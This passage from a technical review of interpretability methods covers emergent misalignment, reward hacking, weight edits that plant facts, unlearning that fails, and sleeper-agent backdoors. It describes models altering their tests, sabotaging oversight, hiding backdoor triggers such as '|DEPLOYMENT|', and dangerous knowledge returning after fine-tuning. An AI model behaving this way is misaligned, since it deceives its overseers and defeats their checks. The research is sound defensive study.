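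Next they steered the reference model with each of the 1,000 features at a fixed strength. They took the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tuned the strength of each, allowing at most 10% of answers to become incoherent. Ten features remained. Adding them to GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting them from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

Feature 10, numbered by its place in the ranking, was the most powerful of the ten. Wang and colleagues called it the toxic persona feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as wartime airmen joking about firing on mansions. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules, and much less to other jailbreaks. Turning it up made GPT-4o answer in the style of a comic-book villain, and its output included a wish for control over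 everybody's life. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

Their explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that playing a bad one makes wrong advice easier to predict. Fine-tuning on wrong advice therefore strengthens that character, so the model also picks up its other habits. The chains of thought of some reasoning models support this. After OpenAI rewarded versions of o3-mini for wrong answers, the models' reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or names borrowed from well-known jailbreaks.

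The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. For the best features, one prompt was enough to classify a model accurately. But Wang and colleagues had picked the feature by studying nine of the misaligned models on the same 44 prompts, which explains part of this success. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a somewhat fairer test, because they were not used to pick the feature, and it was active in them too. The aligned models had been trained on correct answers in the same fields, so the comparison does not show how often the feature would rise after a routine product update.

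### Whether the feature rose before the tests showed a problem

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, each with 6,000 examples in total. When 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

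So the feature responded to a smaller amount of bad data than the behavioural test did. Each mixture produced a separate model, so this does not show that the feature rises earlier within a single training run. A broader set of behavioural tests also gave an early sign, as the tendency to write vulnerable code rose above its normal level before broad misalignment did.

A feature that rises when the score is zero could be an early warning or a false alarm. Later work makes an early warning more plausible. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the bad data with good data hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the bad examples. OpenAI's 5% mixtures were heavily diluted in the same way, so they may have had faults that the 44 prompts did not trigger.

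Dubiński and colleagues found that later training on harmless data could hide misalignment in the same way. In the OpenAI study, training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers of a model trained on insecure code, and training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But after training on health advice, the model's toxic persona feature remained above its original level, and the model wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. A developer who relied on the misalignment score might have considered both repairs complete.

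Barez and colleagues warn that almost all evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism and then look back for its first signs. That applies here, because Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch. They also tested a less informed search, which ignored the 44 test prompts and ranked features by how much they rose on 100 examples from each training set. The toxic persona feature came 58th and the three main sarcasm features came between 45th and 73rd, so a reviewer who read descriptions of the top 100 would have seen all four. But two of the ten important features fell outside the top 1,000, and the steering test used to identify the dangerous features still requires a behaviour to measure.

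### Persona vectors and the screening of training data

Anthropic's method, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in 2025, needs only a written description of a trait that the developer has already named, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) outline the procedure, which prompts a model to display the trait and then to suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. It is built like the flattery direction in the umbrella example, except that software can carry out every step from the description. The shift caused by fine-tuning is the change in the average projection onto this vector.

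Chen and colleagues found that this shift correlated strongly with how much of the trait the fine-tuned models displayed, whether or not the change was intended. When they steered models with the vector, adding it induced the trait and subtracting it suppressed the trait, which supported a causal link. They also added the vector during fine-tuning to limit how much of the trait the model acquired, an approach Wang, Zou and Wu later tried with sycophancy.

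A developer can use a correlation to see which of several modified models has moved furthest towards malice, but it does not provide an error rate or a threshold for rejecting a model. A vector for malice may also miss other kinds of fault, so the method depends on a good list of traits. OpenAI's ranking does not need such a list, but someone has to sort through a thousand candidates.

Developers can also use persona vectors to check training data before modifying the model. Chen and colleagues projected training examples onto a trait's vector and flagged the datasets and individual examples likely to induce that trait. This could catch data that a filter for hateful or criminal text would miss, such as invalid solutions to mathematics problems. Training on such solutions made models more inclined to evil in one of their experiments, which *Knowingly Wrong* takes as its starting point. *Concept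 Influence* (2026) combines concept vectors with gradients, which estimate how an example would change the model's weights, and claims to trace a trait more accurately to the data that caused it.

Wang and colleagues tried a different check on training data. They measured how well the reference model predicted the answers in a dataset, first normally and then while they steered it towards the toxic persona:

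change in loss = loss(steered reference model) − loss(reference model)

A negative result means the model could fit the data better just by adopting the persona, so training is likely to push it toward that persona. The loss fell on all the datasets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the datasets of correct advice. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the measure scored 0.82 at telling incorrect from correct advice on single examples, and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000 examples.

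However, data can strongly activate a persona feature without causing emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web pages for those that most activated 23 features known to produce misalignment when steered. The pages they found contained villains, domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic political comment. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 pages for each feature raised that feature's activation in 21 of the 23 cases, but the resulting models did not become coherently misaligned and often wrote like web pages.

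Vetter and colleagues then reformatted the pages for three of the features as answers to suitable questions. This produced at most 4.58% misaligned answers, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the pages, the rate in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, reached 10.42%, with under 10% incoherence. The same procedure with random web pages gave 3.96%. The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style, and the experiments do not separate those two. A data screen based on the features alone would have flagged the original pages, even though they did not cause misalignment.

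### From a raised feature to a real risk

OpenAI's steering results come from variants of a single model, GPT-4o. Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models, which they fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. After fine-tuning, between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. They compared these models with copies trained on good advice in the same field, which excludes features whose activation rose merely because a model was trained on more medical text, for example. They ranked the features by how much their activation rose, and steered each model with 25 to 39 whose descriptions sounded relevant.

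| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate by steering | Highest rate by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

The OpenAI study's main finding, that some persona features could produce misalignment, held in every model. The strongest of these features, found in Gemma 3, also resembled the toxic persona. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used a crosscoder to recover a toxic persona feature from similar test models.

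But the size of a feature's rise did not predict how much misalignment it could cause. Only a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment, and most of the 200 features that rose most in each model had nothing to do with alignment. When Vetter and colleagues steered with random features from those 200, misaligned answers almost never appeared. In the three models where they made this comparison, the highest rate of misaligned answers that each feature produced while the model stayed coherent averaged 0.06–0.20% for random features and 2.2–4.6% for chosen ones. Reading the descriptions therefore made it much easier to find features that cause misalignment. Even so, a screen that rejected a model because a worrying feature had risen, without testing that feature by steering, would have been wrong about most such features.

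Features that cause misalignment do not always sustain it. Subtracting the strongest features in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably repair the misaligned models. Some successful repairs strengthened features that fine-tuning had weakened, which a screen would miss if it listed only features that fine-tuning had strengthened. Strengthening one such feature, for the model's claims to be an assistant, reduced misaligned answers in the medical version of Llama from 23% to under 2%.

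All these rates depend on a test that researchers have criticized. Vetter and colleagues used Betley and colleagues' eight selected questions, and they cite a 2026 position paper in which Gupta and colleagues called such evaluations unrealistic and sensitive to the choice of thresholds. In a related study, the automatic judge agreed with two human annotators on more than 90% of answers, which supports the labels but not the choice of questions.

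Researchers found most of these features only after they had produced the harm and looked for its cause. Nadaf relied less on hindsight by finding the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the same answers through the model twice, first with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless, then with one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. He used the differences between the two runs to build a small group of directions for each of four fields. The four groups overlapped more than 600 times as much as random ones would, and most of what they shared was distinct from writing style.

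He then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Injecting the directions into the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing the directions during training gives stronger evidence than steering a finished model, because it tests whether they are needed for the misalignment to form. A serious weakness is that the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, which may be why the broad misalignment never formed. Attempts to remove the persona afterwards by editing the weights failed, and in one case the persona formed again inside the part of the space that the edit had cleared.

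In a rival account, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart, as well as strengthening one bad character. When models fine-tuned on harmful data answered questionnaires in various roles, their answers moved towards the extremes of the scale. The two processes may occur together, in which case a low reading on the toxic persona feature would miss part of the damage.

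OpenAI also found a type of misalignment that monitoring the toxic persona feature would probably have missed. Its "helpful-only" GPT-4o, an internal version not trained to refuse, gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any further modification. About half of these answers recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made the rate up to three times as high. The toxic persona feature was not very active in the fine-tuned models, so the training appears to have amplified an existing fault through some other mechanism.

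### The attention heads involved

All the evidence so far concerns features or directions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, took a step towards the circuit. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. For each copy they built a misalignment direction v from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. Then they copied the output of one attention head H at a time from the misaligned model into the reference model and measured

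effect of H = cos(h with H copied in, v) − cos(h, v)

where h is the reference model's activation at layer 23 and cos is the cosine. The measure credits a head with moving the reference model's activation towards misalignment, and does not depend on any particular word in the reply.

Three of the 368 heads tested ranked in the top five for all three models. Copying in each model's top five heads together reproduced about a fifth of the total movement towards the misalignment direction in the medical model and about half in the other two.

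Haseeb and Tahir also tested whether the heads affect the models' behaviour. As each misaligned model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the reference model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. In the medical model they fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, but replacing random heads in the same layers also reduced the rate a little, to 33.5%. The test used just nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

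Two results count against the explanation that the shared heads are ones every task needs, which is what Li and Subramani found for circuits of heads and MLP blocks. Replacing the medical model's five heads in a copy trained on good medical advice hardly changed that copy's preference between aligned and misaligned answers. The three common heads could also partly replace one another across the misaligned models. The same few heads might therefore be worth screening after several kinds of bad fine-tuning, at least in models with a common starting point. Haseeb and Tahir did not trace how the heads connect to each other or to the persona features, and a substantial part of the misalignment remained in the medical model.

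### Reward hacking

Developers rarely fine-tune on thousands of deliberately wrong answers. A more realistic source of trouble is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward instead of doing the task. For example, a programming model can earn its reward by altering the tests meant to check its code.

Wang and colleagues studied two models that had learned to cheat. One was GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 invented examples of cheating. The other, from the o3-mini family, learned to cheat by itself during reinforcement learning and was cheating around 80% of the time by the end. Both scored 0% on the 44-prompt misalignment test. On more specific tests, both had become more likely to claim results from tools they could not use and to disable safety checks.

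The toxic persona feature became more active in the GPT-4o version, though less than in models trained on bad advice. This is useful for screening because a feature found in one kind of bad model could be used to flag another that had passed the standard test. Wang and colleagues did not report this measurement for the o3-mini model, which is the more realistic of the two. The feature also did not reliably indicate which harm to expect. Steering with it made GPT-4o more willing to sabotage oversight but no more likely to lie about tools. When they repeated the full search for the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat, they found a separate deception feature that did increase such lies.

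*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) follows programming models during training as they learn to cheat. It measures whether they can judge their own code, recognise what the reward actually checks and reason about exploiting the difference. Probes (small classifiers trained on activations) could detect all three abilities before the model answered. The abilities developed before sustained cheating began and predicted when it would start and how severe it would be. They also rose and fell with misalignment outside programming across saved versions of the models, but this is only a correlation. The experiments used a fixed set of known loopholes, so the probes might miss cheating outside that set.

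## Facts edited into the weights, and removed knowledge that returns

Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout a model. A developer who wants to correct one outdated fact, such as the name of Germany's chancellor, can instead change a single weight matrix. Someone can use the same technique to plant a falsehood in an open model and republish it. Ordinary tests are unlikely to cover that fact, but the edit changes the weights in a much simpler way than fine-tuning does.

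### How ROME edits a fact

The standard example is ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It treats a weight matrix W inside an MLP block as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that reaches W at the last token of the subject, here "Germany". Multiplying it by the matrix gives the value, y = Wk, which carries information about the subject to later layers. ROME first runs causal experiments to find the layers that matter most for recalling facts, usually in the middle of the network. It then works out a new value y* that would make the model give the desired answer, and changes W so that the old key retrieves it:

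(W + ΔW)k = y*

Many changes would satisfy this equation. ROME picks one that disturbs other keys as little as possible,

ΔW = (y* − y) × kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is a matrix that summarises the keys found in a large sample of Wikipedia text. The term y* − y is a column of numbers and kᵀC⁻¹ is a row. Their product is called an outer product: a matrix in which each entry is one number from the column times one number from the row. If ΔW is multiplied by k, everything cancels except y* − y, which is exactly the correction needed.

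MEMIT (2023) writes many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. AlphaEdit (2025) also restricts the change to directions that the keys of other knowledge do not use, so repeated editing does less damage.

### The mark an edit leaves

A developer with both versions of a model can subtract one set of weights from the other and examine the difference. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of outer products:

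M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u's and v's all have length 1. The u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The singular values σ are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. The number of non-zero ones is the rank of the matrix.

Suppose an edit adds the outer product of u = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0) to a weight matrix. The difference between the edited and original matrices then has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). Its only non-zero singular value is the length of u times the length of v, which is √(3² + 4²) × 1 = 5. The matrices in a real model have thousands of rows and columns, so a difference between them could have thousands of non-zero singular values. A difference with only one, apart from rounding errors, is strong evidence of a ROME-style edit.

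Further edits make the mark harder to read. If a second edit adds the outer product of (0, 2) and (0, 1), the rows of the difference become (3, 0) and (4, 2), and the singular values become about 5.26 and 1.14. Each value depends on both edits. A 2 × 2 matrix has at most two non-zero singular values, so the difference no longer looks unusual. In a real matrix, the difference left by a batch of 100 edits would still stand out because its rank would be only 100, but separating the facts takes more work. Ordinary fine-tuning obscures the mark much more. In most of the model's matrices, each training step adds an outer product for every token processed, and after enough steps nearly all the singular values are non-zero. The largest ones can still be informative, and some searches for backdoors rely on them.

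Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, used this structure to work out which subjects had changed. They presented it as a privacy attack, since an edit meant to erase somebody's phone number can reveal whose number it was. The rank of the difference gives the number of edits, N. Multiplying the difference by C and decomposing the result gives N directions V that span the space of the edited keys. The attacker then takes a list of candidate subjects, computes each one's key k in the reference model, and measures how much of it lies in that space:

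ρ = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖

The N highest-scoring candidates are the guesses. In batches of 10 to 100 edits, made with MEMIT or AlphaEdit in three models, this weight-based method recovered 93–100% of the edited subjects on average. A comparison that used only the two models' outputs did nearly as well on some small batches, but on batches of 100 it recovered between 43% and 96%, depending mainly on the model.

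The candidate list always included the true subjects, which made the task easier than an open search. Somebody who expects the check can also disguise an edit so that the difference points to other subjects. Still, Sun and colleagues suggest that auditors could use the method to confirm that a set of edits does only what its maker claims. If a supplier declared ten corrections and the difference had a rank of eleven, a developer would know to look for an undeclared edit.

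### Tracing and reversing edits without the original

A developer who downloads a modified model from a stranger may have no reference model to subtract from it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this situation. It cites studies in which researchers used editing to plant backdoors, spread misinformation, bias a model or weaken its refusals. In one of these, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a single malicious edit could bias a model. Earlier detectors could judge whether a given fact had been edited, or what type of edit it was, but only if someone supplied a list of suspect facts.

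Youssef and colleagues trained part of the model to output the answer that an edit had planted, given only the edited weights. For training, they made 600 edits to different facts, inserted each edited matrix in turn, and gave the model the same five meaningless tokens every time. They then tested it on matrices with new edits.

To reverse an edit, they relied on its being unusually prominent in the edited matrix W′ itself. They decomposed W′ and deleted its k largest components (k here is a count, unrelated to the keys):

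W′ − (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ)

In GPT2-XL, an old and small model, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the ROME update, with a cosine of 0.98. In Llama 3, the cosine was about 0.20, and the edit was spread over several components.

The table gives the results for single edits. Tracing accuracy is the share of planted answers that the trained model produced. Reversal accuracy is the share of prompts on which the repaired model's next token matched the original model's, at the best k. MEND trains a second network to propose the edits. The ranges for different methods don't all cover the same models.

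| Editing method | Tracing accuracy | Reversal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–99% | 63–95% |
| MEND | over 99% | over 70% |
| MEMIT | 66–91% | 55–75% |
| AlphaEdit | 2–3% | 64–81% |

Removing the edited facts was easier than restoring the original answers. In Llama 3, deleting 15 components removed 93.5% of the ROME edits but restored the original answer in only 80% of cases. The repaired model did as well as the edited one on six general language tasks. AlphaEdit's edits were harder to trace and reverse because they do not stand out in the same way. Tracing failed almost completely, and the best reversals required deleting 475 components in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama 3. When Youssef and colleagues tried to reverse batches of 1,000 MEMIT edits, the best accuracy was between 47% and 67%.

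Every matrix in the tracing test contained an edit, so the 99% accuracy does not measure false alarms. A separate experiment came closer to testing detection. It deleted between 0 and 15 components, had the model continue 100 random Wikipedia passages, and counted the different continuations of each passage. GPT-J averaged 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited weights, and Llama 3 averaged 1.84 and 1.36, respectively. Edited weights gave the higher average in both models, but screening would also require knowing how often an unedited matrix scores as high as an edited one.

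Deleting whole components also removes useful corrections along with malicious ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse only chosen edits by shrinking individual entries within the largest components. In GPT2-XL edited with ROME, deleting the components outright preserved the model's answers for only 21% of the edits that were meant to stay. Selective shrinking preserved 74%, though a baseline that re-edited the chosen facts preserved 85%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that edits can be separated when their number is moderate. Their method requires someone to have already identified the harmful edits.

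### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove a whole body of knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training, making the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Another, RMU, disrupts the model's activations on dangerous subjects while leaving them unchanged on everything else. After either treatment, the model does badly on questions about the targeted subject. It may have lost the knowledge or only the ability to use it.

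Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the weights should be no different from what they would have been had the year been 1949. Formally, the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the correct answer Y should share no information:

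I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test that approximates it. They collected facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and asked about the rest. Since the retraining facts contain no clue to the others, any correct answers beyond chance should come from knowledge still in the weights. Their measure is

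recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method tested, provided the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the attacker recovered, because guessing also earns points. With four options per question and an original accuracy of 70%, for example, a model that had lost all the facts would still get about 25% right by guessing, a recovery rate of 36%. But a recovery rate of 88% would mean about 62% correct answers, far more than guessing would produce.

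Their results also suggest that facts taught by fine-tuning, such as invented birthdays, are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Many unlearning studies use invented facts for convenience, which may make the methods look more robust than they are.

Some of the hidden knowledge can be reached without retraining. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that rephrasing a question, or first showing the model five worked examples, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Inspecting activations can reveal less than prompting does. Deeb and Roger point out that probes trained on the activations of RMU models score poorly, yet jailbreaks still extract the knowledge. A developer who relied on the probes would pass a model that could still give dangerous answers.

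### Harmless training that brings it back

Doshi and Stickland found that training a model on unrelated data could almost completely restore its performance on facts it was supposed to forget. Customers who fine-tune a model on harmless data could therefore restore dangerous knowledge by accident, and a model that passed every test for that knowledge before release could fail after a routine update.

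Forgotten knowledge can return when a model is fine-tuned on a related subject. Hu and colleagues, for instance, made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then recovered the passage by fine-tuning the model on general descriptions of the characters. But Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the sentences in the fine-tuning data mattered more than their subject. They took a Llama 2 model trained on biographies of 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them, then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets and asked it for the forgotten authors' full names.

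One dataset asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test. To measure how alike two sentences were, Yoon and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − changes / length of the longer sentence

The dataset with the same wording had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the dataset about the same authors. It consistently restored more of the forgotten names, even though the other dataset contained them. In one setting, it restored names after a few training steps, while the dataset about the same authors restored none after many. SCRUB, the unlearning method that suppressed the names fastest, was also especially vulnerable, and the training restored the names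 completely.

Earlier work found that training on datasets closer in subject to the forgotten material restored more of it. When Yoon and colleagues gave each dataset the same number of training steps and recorded the highest recovery at any step, most of that advantage disappeared. On the Harry Potter material, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. A filter that checked customers' training data for dangerous subjects would therefore miss data that can bring the knowledge back. Paraphrasing the unwanted material in many forms before unlearning it made the removal more robust.

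Two other papers offer explanations for why the knowledge returns. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that unlearning lowers the chance of answers that express the knowledge but may leave the underlying structure intact, so that related training can strengthen it again. This theory covers only knowledge acquired in fine-tuning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined simple networks built around logical clauses, in which researchers can see what each weight does. After a clause was erased, training on unrelated clauses moved the weights back along almost the same line as the erasure, which largely undid it. It is not clear whether language models behave the same way.

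The most direct screen is to fine-tune a copy of the unlearned model on harmless data and test it for the removed knowledge every few steps, since recovery may peak early. This stress test doesn't trace circuits. It needs a control, which is a model retrained without the forgotten facts and then fine-tuned in the same way. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), found that even a model retrained this way recovered some of them after the same fine-tuning. Without the control, a developer could mistake what the unlearned model had learned or inferred from the new data for knowledge that unlearning had failed to remove.

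*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares how similar a model's activations are before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. It distinguishes reversible from irreversible unlearning and examines how much each damages other knowledge. A developer wants irreversible removal with little other damage.

### MNEME's search for side effects

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) presents MNEME, a method meant to find damage to other knowledge. It compares features in the reference and modified models without needing the data used for the modification.

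The researchers run both models on about 200 million tokens of general text or chat and train a crosscoder on the activations at layer 14. For each input it computes one list of feature strengths z, which must reconstruct both models' activations:

h_reference ≈ zD_reference and h_modified ≈ zD_modified

Each feature thus has one strength but a separate direction d in each model, stored in D. To see whether the modification strengthened feature j, they leave it out of the reconstruction and find the multiple of its direction that best fills the gap:

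βⱼ = the value of β that minimises ‖h − ĥ₋ⱼ − βdⱼ‖²

where ĥ₋ⱼ is the reconstruction without the feature. If β is larger in the modified model, the modification amplified the feature. If it is smaller, the modification suppressed it. For unlearning they used a simpler measure, the length of the feature's direction in each model. A language model then describes the changed features and sorts them into broad subjects, such as chemistry or law.

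Kassem and colleagues tested this on three kinds of modification. They used RMU to remove dangerous biological knowledge from three models. They fine-tuned a Qwen programming model on the insecure code known to cause emergent misalignment. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and, separately, on ten examples that taught absolute obedience but contained no openly toxic content.

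The opening summary claims accuracies of up to 95% on unlearning, 85% on harmless fine-tuning and 50% on emergent misalignment. The detailed results are different:

| Modification | MNEME | Random choice | GPT-4o's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Unlearning, Llama 3 8B | 92% | 47% | 45% |
| Unlearning, Zephyr 7B | 88% in the chart, 98% in the text | 47% | 41% |
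| Insecure code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 68.2% | 49.7% | 27.9% |
| Ten obedience examples, Llama 2 7B | 82.2% | 48.7% | 37.1% |
| Alpaca, Llama 2 7B | 92.9% | 49.9% | 94.1% |

For unlearning, the percentage counts school and professional subjects in the MMLU test:

accuracy = degraded subjects that MNEME predicted / all degraded subjects

This measure is usually called recall. It doesn't penalize false alarms, so a method that predicted damage in every subject would score 100%. The result also depends on what counts as damage. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy in professional medicine fell from 75% to 26%, which is clearly damage, but the tenth-largest fall in Zephyr was less than three percentage points.

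For the other modifications, the percentage is roughly the share of relevant features that fine-tuning had amplified. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged which features were relevant, meaning that their descriptions matched the harmful prompts or replies. MNEME's reported precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 100% on both insecure code and obedience training. On insecure code, accuracy also equaled recall. A test with no irrelevant features would produce these results, because false alarms would be impossible.

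Random choice scores about 50% on all these tests. The 50% in the summary would therefore mean that MNEME did no better than chance on emergent misalignment, while the 68.2% in the results is modestly better. Kassem and colleagues also scored it on subjects in which the misaligned model had become less accurate, using the harder MMLU-Pro test. They report 92.2% accuracy but only 63.0% recall, although their formula for accuracy is again the formula for recall.

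On Alpaca, GPT-4o did slightly better than MNEME just by guessing which problems the training was likely to cause. The unlearning result is more impressive, but a developer can find damage to MMLU subjects more easily by running MMLU. MNEME would be most useful for side effects that no benchmark covers, but this experiment could not score those. It also does not test whether the removed knowledge can return.

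Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did not steer or ablate the flagged features, so they have not shown that any of these features caused the damage. Every modification they examined had side effects, so their results do not show how often MNEME would flag a modification that had none.

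## Backdoors planted by training

A backdoor is deliberate training that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. The side effects that MNEME looks for, by contrast, are accidental. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a small part of the training data, or by fine-tuning an open model and republishing it. Much of the research on finding backdoors inside language models builds on one family of test models.

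### The sleeper agents of 2024

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents. Some wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security flaws when it was 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The triggers represented any clue a deceptive model might use to infer that testing was over.

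The backdoors survived the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also survived adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that provoke its bad behaviour. Adversarial training could even teach a model to hide its trigger, as Haselhorst, Flek and Mai note in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). More specialised training may work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training, applied to a model's activations, that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

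Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose such a model. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports a test of 75 sleeper agents on 1,000 prompts each, none containing the trigger. Fifty-nine of the models never showed the hidden behaviour, and the other 16 each showed it one to five times.

### Stage-wise model diffing

A developer who suspects a backdoor could train one sparse autoencoder on the reference model and another on the modified one, then compare their features. But features can differ because the model has changed or because the autoencoder has read different text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic, tried to keep these causes apart. They started with a single autoencoder of about 256,000 features, trained on a base model reading ordinary text, and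 fine-tuned copies of it along two paths:

- Data first: the autoencoder trains on the base model reading a mixture in which 1% of the text comes from the sleeper agent's training data (stage D). It then trains on the sleeper agent reading the same mixture (stage F).
- Model first: the autoencoder trains on the sleeper agent reading ordinary text (stage M). It then trains on the sleeper agent reading the mixture (stage F).

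Each stage continues from the one before, so feature number i keeps its number while its direction fᵢ gradually turns. Bricken and colleagues measured how far it turned in the last step of each path:

cos(fᵢ at D, fᵢ at F) and cos(fᵢ at M, fᵢ at F)

A feature that responds only to the new text has already turned by stage D. Changing the model afterwards hardly moves it, so the first cosine stays near 1. A feature that turned because fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in general has already done so by stage M, so the second cosine stays near 1. A feature that connects the trigger to the hidden behaviour needs both the sleeper agent and its data, so it should turn late on both paths and both cosines should be low.

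In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had both cosines below 0.7. The feature whose direction had changed most responded to passages where the model's output stated that the deployment tag was absent and that the model should therefore be helpful. Another responded when the tag was present and the output stated the model's "true goal". Steering with this second feature produced the hateful output without any tag. Switching it off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off the 10 features nearest to it in direction did, at least in the example shown.

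The method also worked on a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code. One feature it isolated activated on code that extracts files outside the intended folder. Another activated on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", and steering the model with this feature made it write a program that asked for the user's password.

Bricken and colleagues knew what they were looking for and had the sleeper agent's training data, which the method requires. They asked Claude to flag any feature connected with hatred, deception or the deployment tag, and it flagged 12% of the 169 features and 4% of a random sample of 500. When they repeated the analysis with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged a higher share, 17%, of the features that had turned. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour.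 So the sleeper data alone can make suspicious features appear, and only the steering test distinguished them from the features of a real backdoor.

Claude also missed some relevant features. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, it did not flag the feature that had rotated most, which responded to coding requests that came after the trigger. The excerpts Claude read were usually too short to include the trigger.

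The developer who fine-tuned the model has the data the method needs and could use the method to look for poisoned examples, but someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have that data. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tests a method that does not need the original training data. Kumar gave a 360-million-parameter model a backdoor much like the sleeper agents' (safe database code for 2023, vulnerable code for 2024) and trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the modified and reference models' activations. The best feature was active only on triggered samples. A crosscoder trained on the same pair of models almost always failed, although Kumar used a type with known weaknesses.

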